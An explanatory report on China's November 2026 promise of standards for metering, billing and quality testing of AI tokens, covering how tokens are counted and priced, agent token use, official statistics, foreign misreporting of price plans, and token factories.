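# China's plan for standards on measuring and billing AI tokens

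## What is an AI token, and how is it billed?

An AI token is a piece of text, image, sound or video that an AI model processes as one item. Most companies that sell access to AI models charge by the number of tokens, roughly as a power company charges by the kilowatt-hour. On 20 November 2026, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, China's data policy agency, promised better standards for metering and billing tokens and for testing the quality of token services, the business news outlet Yicai reported in *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). Since March 2026, the official Chinese word for a token has been *ciyuan* (词元).

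Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Building such a model is called training, and running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Customers pay for inference by the token.

### From a typed request to a count

A language model cannot work on letters directly, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits a customer's text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, so 75 words come to about 100 tokens. The tokenizer can assign different numbers to "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, so the same sentence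 can produce different counts at different sellers.

Images and video are also converted into tokens. According to its *Models & Pricing* page, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek converts an image into tokens based on its dimensions and bills them as input. Video takes far more tokens. Liu Qiao, who runs a company in Guiyang that makes AI-generated short dramas, told CCTV News in *按需用、可计价 词元消费时代全面来临* (2026) that producing one second of high-definition video takes very roughly 50,000 tokens, or 3 million a minute.

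The input usually contains more than the customer typed. The program around the model may add standing instructions, earlier messages, attached files, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and markers that show where each message begins and ends. These additions all count as input tokens.

Inference then runs in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text so far and running again to pick the next, until it produces a stop marker or reaches a limit. The tokenizer turns the resulting numbers back into text. Along with the answer, the service typically returns a usage record that gives the number of input and output tokens, and the bill is based on those counts.

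### Why tokens carry different rates

Sellers usually charge more for an output token than for an input token, and much of the gap comes from differences between the two phases of inference. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill, which processes the input, keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy, whereas in decode, which generates the output, the chip spends most of its time loading data from memory. Every output token requires another pass through the model, in which the chip fetches the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the results stored for earlier tokens.

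Servers reduce this cost by handling many customers' requests at once. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares loading the weights once for all of them to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. But the stored results differ for each request, so the chip has to read them separately, which takes longer as the text grows.

*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that, on small devices running models that handle both images and text, each additional output token adds at least ten times as much time as each additional input token. The ratio is probably lower in data centres, which can share the loading of weights across many requests. The gap in prices is also narrower. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) collected rates from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January 2026, and output cost between four and eight times as much as fresh input. DeepSeek currently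 charges three times as much for output as for fresh input. Prices reflect competition and margins as well as the cost of running chips.

A cached token is an input token whose processing the seller reuses from an earlier request. If a customer sends the same long contract with ten questions, the seller can store the results for the contract and skip most of the prefill from the second question on. On most of the January price lists, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input rate, though for one older OpenAI model the rate was half. Caching applied only to requests of a minimum length, which was 1,024 tokens at OpenAI and 4,096 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic charged a quarter more than its normal input rate to write text into the cache, and Google charged for storage by the hour.

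Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer. The tokens in this text are called reasoning tokens, and the seller often hides them. OpenAI bills them at the output rate, although the customer can see only their number in the usage record. A single request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models. If the model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the customer can pay for the request and receive no visible answer.

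### A worked bill

The charge for a request is the token count in each category times the price per token in that category, added up over all categories:

charge = Σ (nᵢ × pᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens in category i, and pᵢ is the price per token in that category. The table applies the formula to a single request, using invented prices.

| Category | Tokens | Price (yuan per million tokens) | Charge (yuan) |
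|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.010 |
| Cached input | 15,000 | 0.4 | 0.006 |
| Output, of which 2,000 are hidden reasoning | 3,000 | 8.0 | 0.024 |
| Total | 23,000 | | 0.040 |

At four fen (0.04 yuan) each, a business that sends a million such requests pays 40,000 yuan. Output makes up 13% of the tokens but 60% of the charge. The hidden reasoning alone costs 0.016 yuan, twice as much as the 1,000 tokens of answer that the customer can read.

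The cache matters just as much. If the seller had treated all 20,000 input tokens as fresh, the input would have cost 0.040 yuan instead of 0.016, and the whole request would have cost 0.064 yuan, 60% more for an identical answer. The total of 23,000 tokens is therefore a poor guide to what a customer owes, because the bill depends on how the seller sorts those tokens into categories.

### Why agents use so many more tokens

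An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. It plans, calls tools such as a web search or a code editor, reads the results, and checks and revises its work. Each step is a new request to the model, and each request normally includes the whole history of the task so far, because the model does not otherwise retain it.

If every turn adds m tokens and the agent takes T turns, the model reads m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second and so on, for a total of m × T(T+1)/2. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses this approximation, which treats all turns as equally long. At 1,000 tokens a turn, ten turns make 55,000 input tokens and fifty turns make 1,275,000, about 23 times as many. An ordinary chat grows in the same way, but it has fewer turns and they tend to be shorter.

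Caching cuts much of the cost. In the fifty-turn example, only 50,000 input tokens are new and the other 1,225,000 are repeats. At the invented prices above, the input would cost 2.55 yuan without caching and 0.59 yuan if every repeat hit the cache. But the number of repeated tokens still grows with the square of the number of turns, and on long tasks they can make up most of the cost.

The most detailed measurement so far comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They gave 500 real software problems to agents built on eight models, ran each problem four times, and compared the token counts with those of simpler coding tasks. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. When they examined one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more closely, cached input was the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work,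 even though an output token cost fifty times as much as a cached input token on Anthropic's January price list.

That multiple is for agents that repair software, which is long work with a lot of reading, and it should not be taken as a figure for agents in general. Other estimates are much lower:

- Analysts at the Chinese financial group CITIC put an agent's task at 10 to 100 times the tokens of a standard chat session, as Shijie Wang (2026), in *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*, reports.
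- Anthropic said in June 2025 that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several agents about 15 times as many, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

The spread is not surprising, since both the kinds of task and the baseline chats differ. It seems safe to say that an agent's task takes at least several times as many tokens as a chat, and that long technical tasks can take a thousand times as many.

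A widely circulated figure also has agents using five times as many tokens as humans. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion, as Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These are shares of total traffic, so they don't show how many more tokens an agent uses for a single task. About 85% of the usage involved cached input, according to eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, so spending will have risen by much less than volume.

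For a buyer, the variation in token use may be a bigger problem than the average. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The extra tokens did not reliably improve the results, and expensive runs often involved opening and editing the same files repeatedly. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with the real figures and were systematically too low. A customer who pays by the token therefore can't know the size of the bill in advance, and owes it even if the agent fails. Standards for counting and charging would not change this, because they cannot set how many tokens a task will take.

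### Metering, billing, pricing and quality evaluation

Public discussion of token standards tends to run together four things that a regulator could treat separately.

Metering is counting the tokens, which gives the figures 5,000, 15,000 and 3,000 in the worked bill. It can go wrong if the seller miscounts tokens or records cached tokens as fresh ones. Wang Yuntao, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes the second problem in *词元该如何定价？* ("How should tokens be priced?", 2026). He writes that only the seller knows how much input came from the cache, and that some sellers charge as if 10% of the input was cached when the true share was 90%.

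Billing converts the token counts into a charge under stated rules, such as whether hidden reasoning counts as output, whether an interrupted answer costs anything, and whether writing to a cache has its own rate. Two sellers with identical price lists can send different bills for the same work if their rules differ.

Quality evaluation tests whether tokens come from the promised model and meet stated levels of accuracy, speed and reliability. Wang Yuntao proposes at least three measures: how many tokens the service produces per second, how long the first one takes to arrive, and how often a request succeeds. These cover only speed and reliability, so a service could do well on all three while running a weaker model than it advertises. Wang also compares a published benchmark built on these measures to a certified taxi meter. This blurs the distinction between evaluating quality and counting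 tokens, because a speed test does not check whether tokens are counted correctly. Even a correct count does not establish what the tokens are worth. Hu Jianbo, who heads a national institute for data research, told CCTV News that equal numbers of tokens can differ completely in value depending on the model, the data and the task.

Pricing sets the rates, which are the 2, 0.4 and 8 yuan in the example. It is easy to confuse with billing, but the distinction is especially important here because companies can follow common billing rules and still set their own prices. Under DeepSeek's terms, for example, the expense is always the number of tokens times the price, but the company reserves the right to change the price.

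Wang Yuntao attributes the spread of electricity to uniform meters together with officially approved tariffs, so the popular comparison of tokens with water and electricity, taken literally, implies that the state will set token prices too. In Yicai's report of his 20 November remarks, Liu describes services that sellers meter in tokens and price by use, and he promises standards for metering, billing and quality. He does not mention the state setting or approving prices. Shijie Wang suggested in June 2026 that oversight of token pricing may come next, but this is a commentator's inference.

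## What did China announce in November 2026?

Liu Liehong made his promise about token standards in a speech at the opening of the 2026 World Computing Conference in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. He briefly outlined the National Data Administration's next steps. The published text of his remarks contains no draft standard, timetable or prices, although some foreign coverage presented the speech as a plan to standardise token prices.

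Changsha has hosted the conference since 2019, and the province uses it to attract business. The Hunan Provincial Government says contracts worth 78 billion yuan were signed over six earlier sessions. An official at such an event can be expected to encourage an industry and would be unlikely to issue regulations there.

### Where the text comes from

The remarks became public on 21 November, a day after the speech. The news service of the *Securities Times*, a financial newspaper, carried them at 16:45, Yicai at 16:49, and National Business Daily and the technology site TMTPost at 16:53. All four reported Liu's remarks in the same words. TMTPost credits the agency's official social media account, so the wording is very probably the agency's own.

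The agency summarised Liu's speech in about 300 Chinese characters, without quoting him directly. He may well have said more in the hall, so a point's absence from the summary shows only that the agency chose not to publicise it.

### Three observations about the market

Liu began by claiming in general terms that tokens link the value of computing power, models and data, and have become a "value anchor" (价值锚点) for the economy. Data are hard to price, and the jargon reflects this practical problem for a data agency. A manufacturer with ten years of repair records, for example, may have no idea what they are worth until somebody puts them to use. If a company trains a model on the records and sells the answers by the token, the sales give some indication of the records' value. Liu said that tokens make the value of data explicit in this way.

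He then described three developments:

- An industry is forming around producing, circulating and consuming tokens. Liu called it a new area of economic growth, though one still in its early stages.
- Token factories are multiplying quickly. In his account, they turn the rental of computing power, the supply of models and the handling of data into a token production service.
- Services are reaching customers in a new way, metered in tokens and priced by call (按调用计价). Training and inference turn an industry's datasets into a service that a seller can measure and deliver.

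Liu most likely used "priced by call" to mean paying by use in general. The Chinese word for "call" (调用) also appears in the usual term for token consumption, and CCTV News uses it for the country's daily token volume. A call is also one request to a model, so the phrase could mean a flat fee per request. But most companies don't charge that way, since a request with 23,000 tokens would cost the same as one with 200.

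On either reading, he was describing what sellers already do. This matters for the argument about prices because a word for pricing appears only in that phrase in the published text, not in his promises about what the agency will do next.

### What the agency promised

The agency had been working on the subject since at least 22 May, when it held a symposium on adding the token economy to its work programme, according to Yicai Global's *China to Advance High-Quality Development of Token Economy, NDA Director Says*. In November Liu promised to find wider uses for token services, improve standards, guide the industry towards orderly development, and avoid low-quality duplicate construction. He tied these promises to the broader aim of a digital economy built on data.

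The clause on standards has fewer than twenty characters, and its wording is loose in several places. The verb *jianquan* (健全), which Chinese officials use often, means to make something sound and complete. It commits the agency to a direction but not to a particular document. The object, "standards and norms" (标准规范), is broader than "national standards" and could include industry guidelines. Liu named metering, billing and quality evaluation, then added *deng* (等), roughly "and so on", which leaves room for other subjects.

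Liu was more specific about high-quality datasets at a forum in Beijing on 3 July, where he promised to speed up the release of national standards on their format, quality evaluation and labelling, National Business Daily reported. He gave no date then either, but he did specify national standards and spoke of releasing them. The difference suggests that the token standards are at an earlier stage, though this is weak evidence because officials do not choose every word with such comparisons in mind.

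The July speech may also hint at how the agency will approach tokens. Liu said that forcing every department, industry and company to store data in one format would be very expensive and often unrealistic. He preferred a layer of common rules that would let different formats work together. A similar approach would let each family of models keep its own tokenizer and standardise how sellers record and charge for tokens. Liu was talking about data formats, so applying his view to tokens is a guess, but it fits the November promise, which covers metering and billing and does not mention tokenizers.

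The promise on duplicate construction followed a public warning in October from Wang Jiandong, an official at the government's State Information Center. He cautioned against simply renaming conventional computing centres "token factories" and against treating the number of tokens used as a substitute for actual performance. The trade site Qianjia describes the warning in *Token经济升温，智算基础设施如何重新定义价值？* (2026). A month before the warning, Beijing's city government had published a plan that included building token factories.

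Liu used his firmest language in the text when he said the agency would "resolutely" (坚决) avoid such construction. He did not say how, and the text does not mention permits, quotas or spending limits, or define "low-quality". Standards for quality evaluation could help, because a common test would give officials some basis for telling a working token factory from a renamed data centre. Liu did not explicitly connect the promised standards to the promise to avoid such construction.

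### What the text leaves out

The announcement lacked the named committee, stated number of drafts and opportunity to object that were part of an earlier formal step in Chinese standard-setting. In April, TC609, the national technical committee for data standards, asked for public comments on drafts of 22 national standards for basic data vocabulary, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026).

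The November text has none of these, and it sets no deadline for drafting a standard or bringing it into force. It contains no penalty for a seller who miscounts tokens or substitutes a cheaper model, and it does not indicate whether the standards will be voluntary. A company that read Liu's remarks on 21 November had no new rule to follow and no reason to change its invoices.

Liu's published remarks also don't mention cached tokens or hidden reasoning, the details that matter most to a customer's bill. A billing standard would have to cover both to be of much use. The remarks don't indicate whether an evaluation of quality would check which model the seller is running, in addition to speed and reliability.

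A notice from TC609 or another standards body inviting comments on a token metering draft would be the clearest sign that drafting of the promised standards had begun. Further speeches repeating the promise would add little evidence of this.

### Is the agency leading the work?

The National Data Administration promised to improve the standards, so it is fair to say that it has publicly taken some responsibility for them, but the text does not establish that it is leading the work. Liu used the verb "guide" (引导) about the industry's development, not the standards. The text does not include *qiantou* (牵头), the usual official term for heading a joint effort, or any other word for "lead".

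It is therefore unclear whether the agency is leading a drafting project. It might organise the drafting, leave it to a technical committee, or share it with other ministries. TC609 is the most likely committee, because the agency guides its work and Liu spoke at the opening of its Standards Week on 18 May. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes that event in *SAC/TC609 Sets Four Strategic Priorities for 2026 Data Standardization* (2026). But Liu did not assign the work to TC609 in the published November remarks.

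### How coverage abroad added prices

Some foreign coverage stayed close to the Chinese text. The Polish financial site Money.pl published *Chiny stawiają "fabryki tokenów". Pekin szykuje nowe reguły* (2026) less than three hours after the first Chinese report. It described a plan to bring order to the AI market and introduce standards for settling charges for AI services. "Introduce" is slightly stronger than Liu's "improve", but "settling charges" is a reasonable translation of "billing", and the summary does not mention state prices.

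The American site 24/7 Wall St. went much further the next day in *China moves to standardize AI token pricing with "token factories" plan* (2026). It wrote that China was in effect creating a price floor, and that a "state-defined token price" would put pressure on prices in other countries. The only source it lists is a post on X by Polymarket, a company that runs prediction markets. The post said China was standardising the "measurement, pricing, & billing" of tokens. The table compares the main claims in the article and the post with Liu's published remarks.

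| Claim | Basis in Liu's remarks |
|---|---|
| Common standards for measuring tokens | Direct: he promised to improve standards for metering |
| Common standards for billing | Direct: he promised to improve them |
| Standardised pricing | None in the promises; he only described services that sellers already price by call |
| A price floor | None |
| A national benchmark price | None |
| AI as a metered public utility | None in the speech; officials and state media have made similar comparisons elsewhere |
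| Government insight into companies' costs and margins | None; he announced no duty to report them |
| A plan to develop a nationwide industry of token factories | Partial: he welcomed their growth and opposed low-quality duplication, but set out no building plan |

A price floor is the lowest price sellers are allowed to charge. Common billing rules would not create one, since a company could follow all of them and still give its tokens away.

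A benchmark price is a more plausible consequence. If sellers counted and categorised tokens in more similar ways, an analyst or exchange could more easily publish a reference price that people could trust. Such a price could come from market data without the government setting it. Liu did not announce a benchmark price, but it is a possible later effect of the standards.

The idea of tokens as a public utility has more support, though not from this speech. In October, Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) compared the token as a unit with the kilowatt-hour. In August, Hu Jianbo of the national data research institute told CCTV News that token factories would supply AI centrally, like electricity, and make tokens as easy to meter and price as water and power. Both comparisons are about measurement and supply. Neither Xinhua nor Hu extended the analogy to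 officially set prices in those passages, though a reader familiar with China's official electricity tariffs might.

It is not clear how "pricing" got into the Polymarket post. It may be a loose translation of the Chinese word for billing (计费), which literally means working out a charge. The writer might also have picked it up from Liu's phrase about services priced by call, or from a speech he gave in August at a data industry fair in Guiyang. Xing Can (2026), a reporter for the newspaper *China City News*, quotes him there as calling the token an important yardstick for the metering, pricing, trading and settlement of AI services. Even in that speech, "pricing" describes a use for the unit, much as buyers and sellers can price rice by the kilogram without the government deciding what rice costs.

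None of this rules out price controls later. Liu did not promise to leave prices to the market, and his list of standards was open-ended. He also belongs to the Communist Party leadership group of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, which has authority over the prices the government still controls. But a forecast that China will eventually regulate token prices would need other evidence, because the published remarks of 20 November contain none.

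## How did the token become an official unit in China?

Liu's November promise came eight months after he gave the token its Chinese name. In the meantime, officials defined the token in draft standards, cited it in economic briefings and proposed trading it. None of these steps made it a legal unit of measurement like the kilogram. The government settled on a name and encouraged businesses to charge by the token, but did not specify how they should count tokens.

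### The naming in March

Liu first used the word *ciyuan* for "token" at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting of officials, executives and economists in Beijing, according to 环球网's *"词元"引爆资本热潮* (2026). Shijie Wang reports that in the same speech, Liu called the token a "settlement unit" (结算单位) that connects the supply of technology with commercial demand, and said that people can measure, price and trade it.

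A settlement unit is what two parties count to work out how much one owes the other, as telephone companies did with minutes of calls. Most AI companies already charged by the token, and the speech gave that practice official approval.

The formal name came from a different body, the national committee that approves scientific and technical terms. Li Zhendong and Wu Xintong (2026), in *智能时代的词元经济范式*, date Liu's speech to 23 March and cite a notice of 25 March in which the committee released *ciyuan* "for trial use" as the Chinese name for the AI token. Later reports tend to omit this qualification. CCTV News wrote in August that the National Data Administration had formally fixed the term, and Xinhua wrote in October that China had adopted it.

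Chinese already had words for other kinds of token. Liu Zongzhi (2026), a reporter for the *Qilu Evening News*, explains that blockchain users say *daibi* (代币), which stresses money and exchange, while computer engineers say *lingpai* (令牌) for a token that grants access to a system. *Ciyuan* combines the character for "word" with one that suggests an origin or basic element. Liu compares this choice to the adoption of *dianhua* ("electric speech") for "telephone" in place of an earlier word that imitated the English sound.

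The new word therefore avoids the financial associations of *daibi*. Liu brought some of them back by describing the token as something people can price and trade, which makes it close to a commodity.

### From a definition to token trading

In April, TC609 included the token in its 22 draft standards on data vocabulary. The drafts give Chinese and English names and definitions for the token alongside terms such as "data value" and "data asset", Xinhua reported. This treated the token as a term in data markets as well as a technical term in AI. A shared definition helps companies use the word consistently in contracts, but it does not establish how a seller should count hidden reasoning or cached input.

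That month the government also began citing token use as evidence of economic growth. On 16 April Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics, gave a figure for the country's daily token use at a briefing, according to TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026). He presented the figure, which had come from the data agency, alongside others for industrial output, such as an 11.2% rise in the manufacturing of digital products.

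At the symposium on 22 May, the agency took up the token economy as part of its work. Yicai Global's account of the meeting describes tokens as the standard measure for metering, billing and compiling statistics on AI services. A token count that is good enough for a company's invoices may still be a poor basis for national statistics.

The most concrete proposal appeared on 8 June in the agency's plan for building high-quality industry datasets. The agency had invited comments on a draft for one week in April, according to *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026), from People's Posts and Telecommunications News, lists the final plan's six lines of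 work, which include expanding the supply of datasets, improving their labelling and "unlocking data value".

The plan encourages industry to "explore" token trading and to build "a data value system based on tokens that is quantifiable and priceable", in Shijie Wang's translation. As worded, this system would use tokens to price data. Wang calls this part of the plan speculative and its wording tentative. It sets no price for data or tokens.

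It isn't clear what token trading would involve. Companies can trade access to a service, or the right to a certain number of tokens at an agreed price. But a trader can't store tokens and resell them like copper, because a model generates each one in response to a particular request. In May, Inner Mongolia launched a trading platform that combines model access, token matching and payment settlement, according to Xinhua. This sounds closer to an online marketplace for AI services than to a commodity exchange.

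The agency repeated the idea of token trading at a press conference on 28 July and explained its purpose more clearly. It wanted the market to agree on "paying for good data", the *Economic Information Daily* reported in *国家数据局：鼓励基于词元应用的商业模式创新* (2026).

At the data industry fair in Guiyang in late August, Liu said authorities were studying subscriptions tied to the value that tokens generate, and payment based on results, according to China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026). Payment by results fits poorly with using the token as a settlement unit. If a company pays two yuan for each customer complaint that an AI agent resolves, it owes the same amount whether the agent uses 20,000 tokens or 2 million, although the seller's costs differ.

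In Guiyang, Liu also named four subjects for further study, Xing Can reported: using tokens to release the value of data, building up the industry, finding suitable business models, and providing rules for safe and orderly development. The last is closest to what he promised in November. By then local governments had begun writing their own policies, and Beijing's city government published a plan for the token economy in late September.

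### Why a data agency took up the token

The National Data Administration is supposed to build a market for data, and it had declared 2026 the year for releasing data's value. China's supply of high-quality datasets grew from more than 35,000 in June 2025, totaling over 400 petabytes, to more than 120,000 a year later, totaling over 1,565 petabytes. Token sales could give some indication of what those datasets were worth, the argument Liu repeated in November.

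The agency also expects those sales to encourage a greater supply of data. If good data improve a model's answers and bring in revenue, the company has a reason to pay for more data, and the owners of data have a reason to supply it. Officials call this cycle a "data flywheel". Ouyang Rihui, an economist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told Xing that data are like uncooked rice and tokens are like cooked rice, because a cook needs good rice to make a good meal.

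A seller of AI services might use token sales to put a price on a manufacturer's repair records. Suppose its service answers questions about repairing machines for 8 yuan per million tokens, while a version trained on the records charges 12 yuan and sells 10 billion tokens a month. The extra 4 yuan per million brings in 40,000 yuan a month, which is a rough ceiling on what the seller would pay for the records each month.

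But the example works only because there are two versions of the service to compare. A typical model learns from a vast mixture of sources, and its revenue also depends on its design, its chips and the seller's reputation. Token counts do not show how much of the revenue comes from each. Even in the example, most of the information comes from the price difference, which has to come from the market.

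Hu Jianbo, head of the national institute for data research, told Xing that, as a rough estimate, a million tokens may be worth a few yuan in general conversation and ten or even several hundred times as much in medicine or finance. Ouyang Rihui and Huang Zhixuan (2026), in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略*, also find that the value of a token to users differs sharply between applications. Officials can take this variation as a reason to invest in specialised data, but it is also a reason to doubt that the token can serve as a "value anchor".

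A more basic disagreement is about what rising token use shows. At a press conference on 24 March, Liu said it meant that the supply of datasets was growing and that the value of data was being released (Wang Junling, 2026, *数据要素价值不断释放*). Yang Wei, who teaches strategy at the business school CEIBS, gives a less flattering explanation in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (2026). Yang notes that the technology company ByteDance reported more than 120 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao model in April, when the latest national figure was 140 trillion, and attributes most of this volume to AI-generated video.

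National token use could rise sharply if people switched from asking for text to asking for video clips, even if no company bought another dataset. A producer of short dramas gave CCTV News a rough rate of 3 million tokens per minute of video. At that rate, 33 million minutes would use about 100 trillion tokens.

Yang also cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. A badly designed workflow uses more tokens than a good one, and bargaining bots on shopping sites can use large numbers of tokens talking to each other without producing any business. There may also be an institutional motive, since an agency responsible for data has an interest in interpreting the growth of AI as a success for data policy. That interest does not make its interpretation wrong, but the national count is not enough to tell whether Liu's explanation or Yang's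 is right.

The agency's idea seems sound in the narrow case where a company can compare a service with and without a dataset, because token sales can then help measure what the dataset is worth. There is much weaker support for the broader claim that token use tracks the value of data across the economy.

### The official count

Officials report "average daily token calls", the average number of tokens that models process in a day, not requests or users. The table gives the main figures up to March 2026, with growth rates calculated from them. Liu announced most of the figures. The figure for the start of 2025 comes from a report on the Fujian provincial government's website about the Digital China Summit of 29 April, and the mid-2025 figure comes from a press conference that TechNode covered.

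| Period | Tokens a day | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion | 21% |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | 76% |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 22% |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | 12% |

The usual claim is that token use grew more than a thousandfold in about two years, and these figures support it. They also show that growth slowed sharply after mid-2025. The figures are rounded, so the growth rates are approximate.

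The annual total for 2025 does not fit the daily figures well. It was about 21,100 trillion tokens, or an average of 58 trillion a day, according to GMT Eight's *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China's AI* (2026), which summarises a national survey of data resources. Even if use had been 30 trillion a day for the whole first half of the year, the second half would have had to average 85 trillion. If use had instead climbed from 1 trillion to 30 trillion during the first half, which is more realistic, the second half would have had to average nearly 100 trillion a day, the level officials give for the end of the year. Either use jumped right after June, or the annual total covers more than the daily figures do.

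### Two figures for June 2026

The problem is much worse for June 2026, which has two reported figures, one almost three times the other. CCTV News reported on 31 August that daily use had reached nearly 175 trillion tokens. Four days earlier, state television had put it at over 500 trillion, according to IT之家's *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿，国产大模型稳居全球第一梯队* (2026).

More sources give the higher figure. *People's Daily* (人民日报) used it in September, without naming a source, in *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026). Xinhua attributed it to the National Data Administration in October. These reports may all go back to a single announcement, so the number of reports is not strong evidence for the figure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state research institute where Wang Yuntao works, also put June's daily use at about 500 trillion tokens in a report of 23 October. It described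 this as nearly four times the December 2025 level, according to an automated news summary, 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026).

None of these reports explains the gap. Timing is unlikely to be the cause, because both figures are for June. The counts might use different methods, for example if one includes cached input and the other doesn't. The lower figure could also be a mistake.

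The best evidence suggests that the two national figures differ in scope. A ByteDance executive said Doubao alone reached 180 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). That is more than the lower national figure of 175 trillion. ByteDance may include use abroad or inside its own products that a national count leaves out, but 175 trillion can hardly be a complete total by ByteDance's way of counting. This makes the higher figure more believable as a measure of all use, though it is an inference from one company's numbers.

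Agents were spreading quickly between March and June, but a change in what the agency counted is a likelier explanation for much of the rise in the national figure from 140 trillion tokens to 500 trillion. Doubao's volume grew by about half between the two announcements, from 120 trillion to 180 trillion. If both national figures covered the same kinds of use, all other models together would have gone from about 20 trillion to 320 trillion, a sixteenfold rise in roughly three months.

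The choice of figures therefore decides the story about growth:

| Comparison | Growth from December 2025 to June 2026 | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 175 trillion with the agency's 100 trillion | 1.75 times | 10% |
| 500 trillion with the institute's own December level | nearly 4 times | about 26% |
| 500 trillion with the agency's 100 trillion | 5 times | 31% |

By the first comparison, growth continued to slow. The third probably mixes two counts and exaggerates the increase. Any claim that use has grown 5,000-fold since the start of 2024 has the same problem, because it compares the new 500 trillion with the old 100 billion. The research institute's comparison is the safest because both of its figures come from one report. It implies a December level slightly above 125 trillion, a quarter more than the agency had announced, which is another sign that the counts differ.

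A metering standard could help here if it also specified which tokens to count in a national total. Liu's published November remarks do not cover that.

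## What are token factories, and why does the government fear duplication?

A token factory is a computing facility that runs AI models and sells their output by the token. From the outside it looks like any other data centre. Data centres have traditionally rented out space or chips, and officials worry that some owners will rename theirs token factories while changing little else, or that every city will want its own.

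### From electricity to tokens

Beijing's first token factory, Beijing Yihao ("Beijing No. 1"), opened in June in one of the city's development zones. A reporter for *Beijing Daily* who visited in September found the machine room dark, because the plant runs around the clock with very few staff. Cold air blown from below keeps the rows of cabinets at 20 to 24°C. Graphics processors and other AI chips inside the cabinets do the calculations, and optical fibres carry the data.

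Besides electricity and chips, a token factory needs a model, often from another company, and software that fits the model to the chips. A large model may be too big for one chip's memory, so the software has to split it across several and coordinate them. In an interview with *Science and Technology Daily*, Xiong Wenxuan, a manager at the group that co-built a factory in Ya'an, Sichuan province, compared this work to oil refining, with raw computing power as the crude oil and each model needing its own grade of fuel.

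When a request arrives, the control software checks the customer's account and sends the request to a group of chips with room for it. The chips process the input (prefill) and generate the answer (decode). The software then counts the tokens and deducts them from the customer's balance. Tongji University's *Wang Hongwei* (2026) reproduces a report by the state television channel CCTV-2 in which an executive demonstrated this by giving an AI agent two commands. Within about a minute, the system showed how many tokens the commands had used.

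A customer who rents chips has to install and tune the model, and pays by the hour even when the chips are idle. A customer who buys tokens pays only for use, so the factory bears the cost of idle chips.

The reward for taking that risk can be large. Chen Hui, who runs the Ya'an factory, calculated that a high-end machine selling tokens at full load earns ten times as much as it would if rented out (Yan Qiao and Huang Ailin, 2026, *四川词元经济发展观察*). On that estimate, the machine would match its rental income at only 10% of full load. But Chen used the list prices of Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, and a new factory may have to charge less to win customers. It also has to pay engineers, and Chen said the scarce specialists who can tune inference earn up to 2 million yuan a year. Xiong's forecast is more modest: he expects the same factory to raise the added value of basic computing power two-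 to threefold.

Model developers used to do all of this themselves, and the largest still do. Liu Li, a technical expert at the company that operates the Beijing factory, told the *Economic Information Daily* that independent factories appeared because the spread of agents pushed up demand so quickly.

### Batching and caching

Chips are expensive, so operators try to get as many tokens as possible out of each one. The two main methods are batching and caching.

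Batching means processing several customers' requests together, so that they share the cost of loading the model's weights. If fetching the weights takes W milliseconds, each request adds r milliseconds of its own, and the batch holds b requests, then

machine time per token = W/b + r

Suppose W is 10 and r is 0.2. A request processed alone takes 10.2 milliseconds of machine time per token. With fifty requests together, each step takes 20 milliseconds and produces fifty tokens, so the machine time per token falls by 96%, to 0.4 milliseconds, though each customer receives text about half as fast. Increasing the batch to 500 requests reduces the machine time only to 0.22 milliseconds per token, and each customer waits 110 milliseconds for every token. The chips may also run out of memory before the batch gets that large, because each request needs its own stored results.

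The method depends on having many customers at the same moment. A machine combining ten requests takes 1.2 milliseconds per token, three times as long as one combining fifty. The operator could put those ten requests on fewer machines, but the other machines would sit idle.

Caching saves work on repeated input. If 80% of a day's input tokens come from the cache, the chips run prefill on only the other 20%. The software has to send each follow-up request to a machine that can reach the stored results, and eventually delete old results to make room.

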